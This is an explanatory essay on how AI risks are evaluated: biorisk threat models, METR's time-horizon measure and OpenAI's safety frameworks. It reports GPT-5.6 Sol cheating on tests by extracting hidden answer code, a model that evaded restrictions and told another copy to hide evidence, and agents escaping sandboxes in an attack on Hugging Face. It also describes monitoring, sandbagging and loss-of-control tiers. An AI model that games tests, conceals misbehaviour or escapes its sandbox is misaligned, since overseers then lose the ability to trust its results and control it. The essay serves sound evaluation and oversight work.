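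The 1.0% is unreliable, because the top of the second interval is more than 80 times the bottom. The sevenfold increase is somewhat more reliable, because some of the biggest unknowns, such as how often an attack would start an epidemic, affect both figures in the same way. The 1975 reactor study was also more reliable about relative risks than absolute ones. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed Righetti's report gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%, a sixfold increase, but they had read his analysis first, so their estimates don't independently confirm his.

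Righetti, who is also a senior author of the laboratory trial, was describing a hypothetical future system. The trial found no sign that mid-2025 models had reached his first threshold, but could not firmly rule this out. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the internet group's rate, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the later estimate by coincidence.) At that upper end, about 17% of people would finish, almost 11 percentage points more than in the internet group. The comparison with his threshold is rough, since most participants didn't yet have degrees and the tasks were simplified.

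### Safeguards before an answer

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having established that the model needed them. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain biological weapons and use them. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional, explaining that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg). A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology and was increasing its safety tests in advance.

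One reason to act early was that the measurement was slow. The laboratory trial began about a month after Anthropic's decision, and its results appeared the following February. By then developers had released newer models. Waiting nine months would have given Anthropic a result compatible with both a doubling and no effect.

One of the two possible mistakes is also much worse than the other, because developers can relax an unnecessary filter on an AI system but nobody can undo an epidemic. Anthropic says it concentrated on biological weapons early because of the possible consequences. Righetti's estimates also support caution, although their ranges are wide. In his scenario, the low end of the range for expected deaths rises from about 150 a year to 1,200. If an AI system had crossed his thresholds, cheap and effective safeguards would be worth having even at the low end.

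Here the threat model did more than the test scores to justify the decision. The scores alone would have shown only that AI systems knew a lot of biology, which medical researchers also want. The threat model let a developer see that an important obstacle might be disappearing and that the harm could be enormous. It also let the developer aim safeguards at particular steps. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a system that blocks direct requests for help with weapons, usually gives only general answers to questions whose purpose could be dangerous or legitimate, and answers basic scientific questions normally.

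This harms some honest scientists, who will get vaguer answers than they need. The standard of proof is also strange, because a developer with weak tests can hardly ever rule a danger out, so "we can't rule it out" may justify keeping the safeguards forever. A developer that dislikes safeguards is tempted instead to run a few easy tests and announce that it has found nothing. Ho and Berg point out that companies have an incentive to test too little. Both problems would be smaller if developers said in advance what result would lead them to remove a precaution. For example, a developer might promise to reconsider if a trial ruled out an increase of more than a few percentage points. The trial would have to be several times larger than Hong's, use the developer's current model and include people with some laboratory training.

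One company's precautions also do little to stop an attacker who can use another company's model. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risks.

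## What can a number show when there is no threat model?

Biologists could list the steps to making a dangerous virus before anyone tested an AI system on them. It is harder to write such a list for a system that can work alone for days, because it might contribute to fraud, hacking, unsupervised AI research or something nobody has thought of. The best argument for measuring first is that all of these threats depend partly on how long and difficult a job the system can finish. A tester who tracks this will have a relevant record whichever threat turns out to matter, and she can start before people agree about the threats. If she waits, she may never be able to get the missing data for the early years.

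METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind, though it isn't a pure example of measuring first. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR chose tasks that indicate whether AI agents could help with AI research. But the score itself does not refer to any attacker, victim or safeguard.

### How the time horizon works

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave 170 tasks to people and AI systems. Most involved software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest took a few seconds, such as recognising which of four file names belongs to a particular kind of program. The longest took a skilled person up to 30 hours.

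To time each task, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, and a computer marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

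AI systems succeed less often at longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The values of h and β are those that best fit the system's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. It is not how long the system can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

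Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a number invented for this example. Halving the task length multiplies the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The odds are even at 60 minutes, about 1.8 to 1 at 30 minutes, and 3.3 to 1 at 15 minutes. They reach 4 to 1, an 80% chance, at about 12 minutes. The same formula gives the other lengths in the table.

| Chance of success | Task length |
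|---|---|
| 99% | 18 seconds |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 12.7 hours |

The gap between 60 and 12 minutes is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The figures at the ends of the table depend much more on the shape of the curve. If success instead decayed exponentially with task length, the same system would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 52 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

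### The threat decides which figure matters

A thief who can attempt the same break-in repeatedly may care about the bottom row of the table. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, he has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so this system could help him with jobs that would take a skilled person more than 12 hours. An extortionist who will set off an alarm if he makes one mistake cares about the top rows, where the system may be reliable for only a few seconds or minutes of work. Both results come from the same curve, but if a tester publishes only the 50% horizon, that figure may not suit either criminal.

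This calculation overstates the thief's advantage, because repeated attempts at one task are not independent. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its chance of solving a random task is 50% with one attempt and 67% with ten, compared with 99.9% if the ten attempts were independent.

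*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An attacker may therefore gain little from the last 90 of a hundred attempts on one well-built system, but gains much more by attacking a hundred different companies, since the AI system may reliably succeed against some of them.

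Which people to time also depends on the threat. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own software as the people who maintained it. A one-hour horizon based on contractors might therefore correspond to about 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work. Contractors are the better comparison if the worry is a criminal who would otherwise hire a stranger, and maintainers are better if the worry is that AI systems will replace an AI company's own researchers.

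The kind of work matters even more. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says that horizons for tasks on a visual computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A system with a two-hour software horizon might therefore have a horizon of only one to three minutes on visual tasks. If a fraud depends on such tasks, the two-hour figure would greatly overstate the system's ability to carry it out.

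### What the series revealed

The trend has been more informative than any single horizon. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than the individual values, because tasks that were too easy or too hard for AI systems would affect all the values in much the same way.

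METR also noticed that o3 was above the trend and suspected that progress had sped up. It later enlarged its set of tasks, and according to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizons of recent models were doubling about every three and a half months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original rate. METR didn't need a threat model to find this out, and it is worth knowing for almost any threat. For example, a government that expected a tenfold increase to take about two years might have had only one year to prepare.

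*How to game the METR plot* objects that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a model that solves one more task is almost bound to continue the trend. This is partly right, because each step up in difficulty multiplies the length of the tasks, so a steady rise in the number solved will look like exponential growth in hours. But the horizon still grows only if new models solve more tasks than earlier ones.

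By 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do to measure the limit of its ability. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's staff warned people not to read much into the jump. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

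In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were worse at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

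### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

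| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest value is more than 20 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three values robust.

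The right way to count cheating depends on what the tester wants to know. If she wants to know whether the model could replace a research engineer, cheating should not count as success, because an employer needs working software. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

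A tester who is worried about hacking has more reason to give a model credit for extracting hidden code, but she shouldn't credit it with the full length of the task. If a person would need 20 hours to do the work but only one hour to find the hidden answer, a model that finds the answer has shown one hour's worth of ability. METR timed people doing the work, so its data don't include how long they would take to find the answer. If the tester instead wants to know whether the model will break rules under pressure, the rate of cheating is the result she needs, and the horizon is irrelevant.

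METR could choose a value without settling any of this, just as people could mark a thermometer before they had a theory of heat. Its standard rule is to count cheating as failure, and keeping to one rule makes it easier to compare models. However, the rule affects a model that often cheats much more than one that seldom does, so the comparison is less fair than it looks. When METR had to assess danger, it relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, which is a conclusion about a particular threat.

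### What makes an evaluation worth having?

Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with the idea of describing an AI system's ability in human working time. A year after proposing it, Ngo set out four criteria for a good evaluation. Testers should be able to measure the ability rigorously, and the result should be informative across a wide range of skill levels, not just near a single pass mark. The ability should also be clearly worrying, and the result should lead to a useful response.

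Rigour and range are both reasons to prefer simple, general measures. Every arbitrary choice gives a tester another way to get the result she wants, so Ngo recommends making an evaluation as simple as possible. The time horizon has a very wide range, covering tasks that take anywhere from two seconds to many hours, but its record on rigour is more mixed. METR (2026) found that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%, and that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the statistical model as AI models mastered the tasks.

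General measures do worse on Ngo's other two demands. Hardly anyone is frightened to hear that a computer can do 12 hours of programming. Ngo thinks tests of hacking or deception are more alarming because they address widespread concerns, whereas tests of automated AI research worry only people who already fear a catastrophe from AI. He also wants an evaluation to mark a point where everyone expects someone to act. He thinks testers who don't know what that action would be should often work it out first.

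Without a threat model that describes any attackers, a tester can still know that people worry about hacking and that a bad result will lead to restricted access. But she will have trouble deciding how bad the result has to be to justify restricting access. Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities had the same gap, since it named worrying abilities without saying how much of each would be dangerous.

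Nguyen and Fithian write that the time horizon helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They also report that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compares the time horizon to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere that did much to draw attention to climate change.

The comparison is a good argument for keeping long records but a weaker one for measuring before understanding. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Charles Keeling began his measurements in 1958. People who saw the curve rise could connect it to a harm because somebody had already worked out how the two were linked. Nobody has an equally good account of what happens to the world when a time horizon rises from 12 hours to 120.

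### Barnes's y-axis

Beth Barnes of METR wants something similar to Ngo's range. In 2024 she told Filan that she would be excited to have a smooth "y-axis", a scale on which researchers could plot a system's ability against time, computing power or the effort testers put into elicitation. They could then see how fast the system was approaching a danger line. The trend would be predictable only if a step near the bottom of the scale meant the same as a step near the top. She suggested building families of tasks in which each task contains the one below it. For example, breaking into one computer is part of taking over a network, which is part of taking over the network and keeping control of it for a month.

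Barnes wanted the scale to measure "the dangerous capability that we’re concerned about", so her proposal still requires some threat modelling. Somebody has to choose the capability and decide where to draw the line. She wants testers to be able to learn something before a system crosses that line.

The time horizon falls somewhat short of her standard for equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for AI systems and compared this with how long it took people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lee gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes and o1 a horizon of 40, so most of that tenfold increase fell in the range where difficulty hardly changed, and it may have been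 a smaller advance than it seemed.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, he thinks nobody can say whether a new model is a big leap or a small one.

That seems too pessimistic about rough comparisons. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. So METR's chart is a good record of which systems were better and roughly how fast they improved, though it is less good at showing what an extra hour means.

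METR has since built another scale to address a particular concern, that AI systems could speed up AI research. It compares how much an AI system and a person must each spend to get the same improvement. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which they do equally well. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% increase in speed. Six AI systems had expenditure horizons ranging from $0 to $3,300.

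This scale gives gradual results, as Ngo and Barnes want, but it also relates to a specific worry, runaway AI research. If the figure rises to $300,000 in a year, people who have that worry will know why the rise matters. The scale still covers only one contest, and a system that does well in it could be bad at choosing what to research.

### Screening, baselines and old records

Early measurement is cheap, as its supporters often say, when it uses a set of questions that a computer can mark in an afternoon. METR's time horizon takes longer to measure. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but software breaks and people have to check for cheating, so the process usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR can't keep up with every release. In early September 2026, its list still had no horizon for GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in AISI's hacking tests. The original human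 timings would have cost about $380,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in the training contest, though METR can reuse them for each new model.

The case for an early baseline is stronger, because models can become difficult or impossible to retest. When METR (2026) introduced its larger set of tasks, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed major changes to the program that ran them. METR still has a horizon for each of these models because it measured them earlier, though the older and newer figures are not perfectly comparable.

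Early records can also reveal surprises, provided that somebody keeps more than the total score. Kwa and colleagues read the transcripts of 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up early in 16, compared with eight for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks. Still, someone who learned in July 2026 that persistent agents could be dangerous could go back to such transcripts and look for the change, which she couldn't do with only a record of percentages.

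Testers can also reweight old results once they have a threat model. Suppose a tester has given two models 80 coding tasks and 20 tasks that require moving from one machine on a network to another. Model A completes 60 of the coding tasks and two of the network tasks, for a total of 62. Model B completes 44 and ten, for a total of 54. A year later, the tester learns that the people most likely to attack water companies are employees who can already program and only need help moving through the network. Without rerunning any tests, she can look up the results of the 20 network tasks and see that model B, which had the lower total, succeeded five times as often as model A.

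Nguyen and Fithian could do their study because METR publishes its results task by task. They used those results to improve the estimates, which is easier than using them to assess a threat. Reweighting can't help if the original tests left out the skill that matters. If the tester had used only coding tasks because they were easy to mark, her comparison could be precise without measuring that skill.

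### Reassurance, easy scoring and unclear warnings

A low score can reassure people more than it should. Barnes said in 2024 that testers had no good evidence of the upper limit of a model's abilities, because somebody might find a better way to bring them out. She would be much more reassured if testers trained a model on examples of a judgement that the dangerous task requires, such as when to abandon a failing plan, and the model still couldn't learn it. In most cases she knew of, a model with enough examples did about as well as people.

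A threat model makes it easier to say what a low score rules out. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. It judged the model low-risk for two threats, automated AI research and AI systems replicating on their own. METR had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in these ways, and the new horizon was in line with the trend. Neither a time horizon nor METR's 2024 protocol covers the harm a system could do by advising people, but someone who saw only the horizon estimate might have thought the model was safe in general.

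Numbers also draw attention to whatever is easy to score. Testers prefer tasks that a computer can check, and developers can train a model on those same tasks by trial and error. So the scores probably rise fastest in the areas where developers can most easily make progress. The weak results on judgement in METR's November update suggest that this is happening. A tester who had started from a threat would at least have asked whether it depended on judgement. The answer could have made her less worried about some threats that do, and more worried about any that need only work a computer can check, such as writing code that breaks into a particular system.

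A warning can be hard to interpret even when testers notice it, as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol shows. In June 2026, METR reported the high rate of cheating, along with incidents inside OpenAI in which a model had tried to get around restrictions or told another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took it as a good sign that OpenAI had caught and reported such obvious misconduct, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse. But METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it.

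Both points are reasonable, but together they make a high or low rate of cheating hard to interpret. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face the next month ran on a different model, so nobody could have predicted the attack from METR's results. But a tester who already had a threat model of OpenAI's hacking test would probably have seen the high rate of cheating as a reason to check how well the test machines were isolated.

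## Do company frameworks and laws require a threat model first?

They mostly do, at least on paper. OpenAI formally tracks a danger only once it has a plausible account of the harm and a way to measure a model's ability to contribute to it. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice agree to describe how a harm could happen before they judge whether a model is safe enough to release. But when OpenAI tightened its safeguards in 2026, it tied some of them to a model's general capability.

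### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the High and Critical thresholds that the company applied to its hacking tests. It concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes from the capability to a severe harm
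- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: a plausible threat model in this area ends in severe harm
- net new: nobody could have brought about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those attackers, using the tools of about 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way

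A threat model is therefore necessary but not sufficient. OpenAI won't track an ability unless people can both test for it and explain how it would lead to severe harm. In April 2025, only three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

Comparing each model with the tools of 2021 shows increases in risk that build up over several years. Suppose a novice had a 2% chance of making a dangerous virus in 2021, and each year's models add two percentage points. After five years the chance is 12%, an increase of ten points, but a developer who compares each model only with the previous year's will never see an increase of more than two.

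OpenAI writes a threat model for each risk category it tracks and derives the category's thresholds from that model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews and approves the threat model. The threat model also affects how hard testers try to bring out an AI model's abilities, because they aim to match what the attacker it describes could achieve. For example, if OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights, the company would train the model further before testing it, as an attacker could.

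OpenAI runs automated tests first and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If a model scores lower, the group may conclude that no further action is necessary. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. A low score on an automated proxy task can therefore end the testing, even though a model that fails the proxy might still manage the real task.

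### Dangers that OpenAI set aside

OpenAI put five other capabilities into "research categories": autonomous replication, long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), deliberately underperforming on tests, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It promised to develop threat models and tests for them and to publish summaries where feasible.

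OpenAI left these capabilities out of its tracked categories for different reasons. A model that underperforms on tests doesn't hurt anyone directly, but it could hide another danger. OpenAI said it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It had previously tested for replication and long-range autonomy, together with AI self-improvement, under the heading of model autonomy. It now judged that the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category because it saw a distinct path to harm, in which abilities grow too fast for anyone to oversee.

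Here the lack of a threat model clearly held back the response to a danger that was already measurable, at least in part. AISI published its replication tests at about the same time, but under OpenAI's rules a high score on them would not by itself have led to any new safeguards. The only response OpenAI listed for replication was to make it a tracked category. OpenAI had some reason for caution, since the tests didn't show how much harm to expect, but it could have named a score at which it would at least reconsider.

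One entry in the framework came close to describing the attack on Hugging Face more than a year before it happened. In the cybersecurity category, OpenAI warned that a model that was good at hacking and could act alone for long periods might evade monitoring and get past "sandboxing", the isolation that keeps a model away from other computers. OpenAI worried that it would then be unable to track and reduce all the other risks. The framework required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, before any large-scale internal deployment of a model at the High level.

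These safeguards failed to prevent the attack, partly because OpenAI was watching other activities more closely. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its main training runs, which it thought were riskiest. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. According to the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The 2025 entry also described a loss of control inside OpenAI, not an attack on an outside company by agents trying to pass a test. The threat model was of the right general kind, but it was not enough because nobody had worked out which of OpenAI's activities it applied to.

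### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, included persuasion. A model reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not make it a research category. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

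OpenAI's own explanation was narrower. The company said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit the criteria for severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

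OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. It is unlikely to have been measurability, since experiments have measured persuasion's effects on opinions, donations and petitions. It is less clear that the harm is severe enough, because nobody has shown that a model can do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by talking to people.

The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is hard to apply here. The effect on opinions in the British experiments mostly faded within ten months, which makes the harm seem remediable. But if a model changes enough votes the weekend before a close election, the winner stays in office even after voters change their minds back. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) made a similar point about much stronger persuasion, which people might be unable to stop once it started because the model would have persuaded them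 not to. The model might also convince them that it wasn't persuasive.

### Can a developer prepare only for what it can describe?

Persuasion was one example of Mowshowitz's wider complaint that the framework now covered only "specific named and measurable things" that might go wrong. He thought a developer who defends only against moves it can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially against a capable system acting on its own. He wanted OpenAI to track replication fully, even if it wasn't tied to a particular harm, because autonomy was improving so fast.

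Mowshowitz also objected that the 2025 version dropped "unknown unknowns", which the first version had treated as a danger in its own right. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists a process for identifying unknown risks among the first version's contents. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI reviews its risk categories periodically or when it learns something significant. Mowshowitz replied that revising the list once a danger becomes known is completely different from preparing for it beforehand.

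Another complaint was that OpenAI had dropped Low and Medium, two of the four threshold levels in the first version. OpenAI said they played no part in its decisions, but Mowshowitz found them useful for seeing how close a model was to danger. Ngo and Barnes want tests that are informative over a wide range for much the same reason.

One of the Critical thresholds for self-improvement could also come very late. A model meets it by producing a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would be about three generations further on before it could confirm that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a research agent better than any human scientist. Mowshowitz thought the leading indicator was also set far too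 high. He also asked why the High threshold for self-improvement uses a 2024 baseline, since he thought models were already very close to meeting it against a 2021 baseline.

There is still a good case for limiting the list. Testers have limited time. Mowshowitz himself didn't object to giving nuclear weapons a lower priority, and he agreed that being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out. A promise also needs a condition that somebody can check. OpenAI can promise not to release a model that can walk a novice through making a known virus, because experts can test for that ability and argue about whether the model has it. No test result would show that a model had crossed the threshold for unknown unknowns, so OpenAI can't make a useful promise about that.

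His objection is stronger if the list also determines what testers look for. A developer could make firm promises about the dangers it can describe and still pay a few people to search for others, for instance by giving models long, open-ended tasks and reviewing what they do. The first version's process for finding unknown risks was closer to such a search than to a threshold. Searching this way would also make it harder for a company to leave out a danger just by deciding that nobody has described it well enough. This matters because OpenAI writes the criteria and its own leaders decide whether a danger meets them.

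### A second framework, written for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

The new governance framework covers much smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework. It applies to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion of damage would count, but it would be far too small to meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. The new framework also covers dangers that OpenAI had set aside a year earlier, as the table shows.

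| Danger | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Governance framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of "loss of control", which has three tiers |
| Replication and long-range autonomy | Research only | Not separate categories, but the loss-of-control tiers cover autonomy and acquiring resources, and OpenAI calls this part exploratory |
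| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Included with biological and chemical weapons, with threat models still in development |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Left out | Included as "harmful manipulation", without tiers |

The loss-of-control tiers describe how well a model can work alone and hide what it is doing. At the lowest tier, it can finish well-defined coding tasks and will deceive people only in narrow situations where somebody prompts it to. At the middle tier, it can do the work of an expert and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including checks on its written reasoning. At the highest tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading human control.

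These descriptions are useful because they cover concealment as well as skill, and tests of skill alone would miss concealment. But they describe a kind of system more than a path to harm, so a tester who places a model in the middle tier still has to work out what it could do, where, and what would stop it.

In this document, OpenAI explicitly says that it first identifies risks and develops scenarios and threat models, which then inform how it evaluates a model before release. The evaluations are supposed to test the specific threats it has identified. OpenAI then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and writes down why, including foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. If it names the conditions precisely enough, outsiders can use them to argue that it should change its decision.

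Manipulation is an exception to this order. OpenAI says it is in the early stages of learning to assess it, and that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing beforehand. Relying on monitoring is reasonable for an influence operation, which depends on fake accounts, the platforms that carry them and the people who run them. It is less convincing for one-to-one persuasion, which a developer could test before release with the kind of experiment Hackenburg and colleagues ran.

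### Other frameworks and the EU code

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence on its five criteria, and Mowshowitz says the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable came from Meta. OpenAI also says that, like Anthropic, it writes separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards.

Meta and Google DeepMind both considered possible harms before deciding what to test for. In its February 2025 framework, Meta starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, describes scenarios that could produce them, and then considers whether a model would make one of those scenarios possible. Google DeepMind looked for the main paths to severe harm and asked what minimum ability a model would need to play a part in them.

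Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable overall than the last one it had fully assessed. If it was, the company mapped the threat models and ran the detailed tests. Testers therefore didn't have to redo the whole analysis for a model barely better than one they had already studied. The check could, however, have missed a model that was only modestly better overall but much better at the one step that stops most attackers.

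The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted AI 800-1, voluntary guidance on the misuse of AI models. It puts anticipating misuse, including who might misuse a model and how, before measuring the risk.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is the closest thing to a legal requirement to start with a threat model. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to identify the large-scale risks their models pose and write scenarios for them. They then analyse each risk with tests, risk models and other evidence before deciding whether it is acceptable. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks every signatory must consider, which is probably why it appears in OpenAI's governance framework a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list.

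The code also provides for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and abilities. So signatories have to write scenarios but can't limit their testing to what the scenarios describe. This partly answers Mowshowitz's objection, though a developer could satisfy the requirement with a fairly brief search.

California's law works mainly through disclosure. Developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so outsiders can see whether they start with threat models and criticise those that don't.

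### The rewrite that had not appeared

On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the first signs that its model Astra might be Critical, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. The Next Web added that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the document, which the company had described as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing.

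OpenAI gave no date for the new version, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also said that if a model reached that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical, apparently while the 2025 version was still in force. It had paused some of the work on Astra but was still working out some of the rules for such a model.

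OpenAI did publish parts of its new approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI argued that a developer should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.) OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, is arranged by stage instead of by hazard. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. When its own staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. After release, OpenAI tries to prevent misuse and harm from misalignment.

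The monitoring rules that OpenAI announced in August are the clearest change. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Software checks the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If there appears to be a serious breach and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

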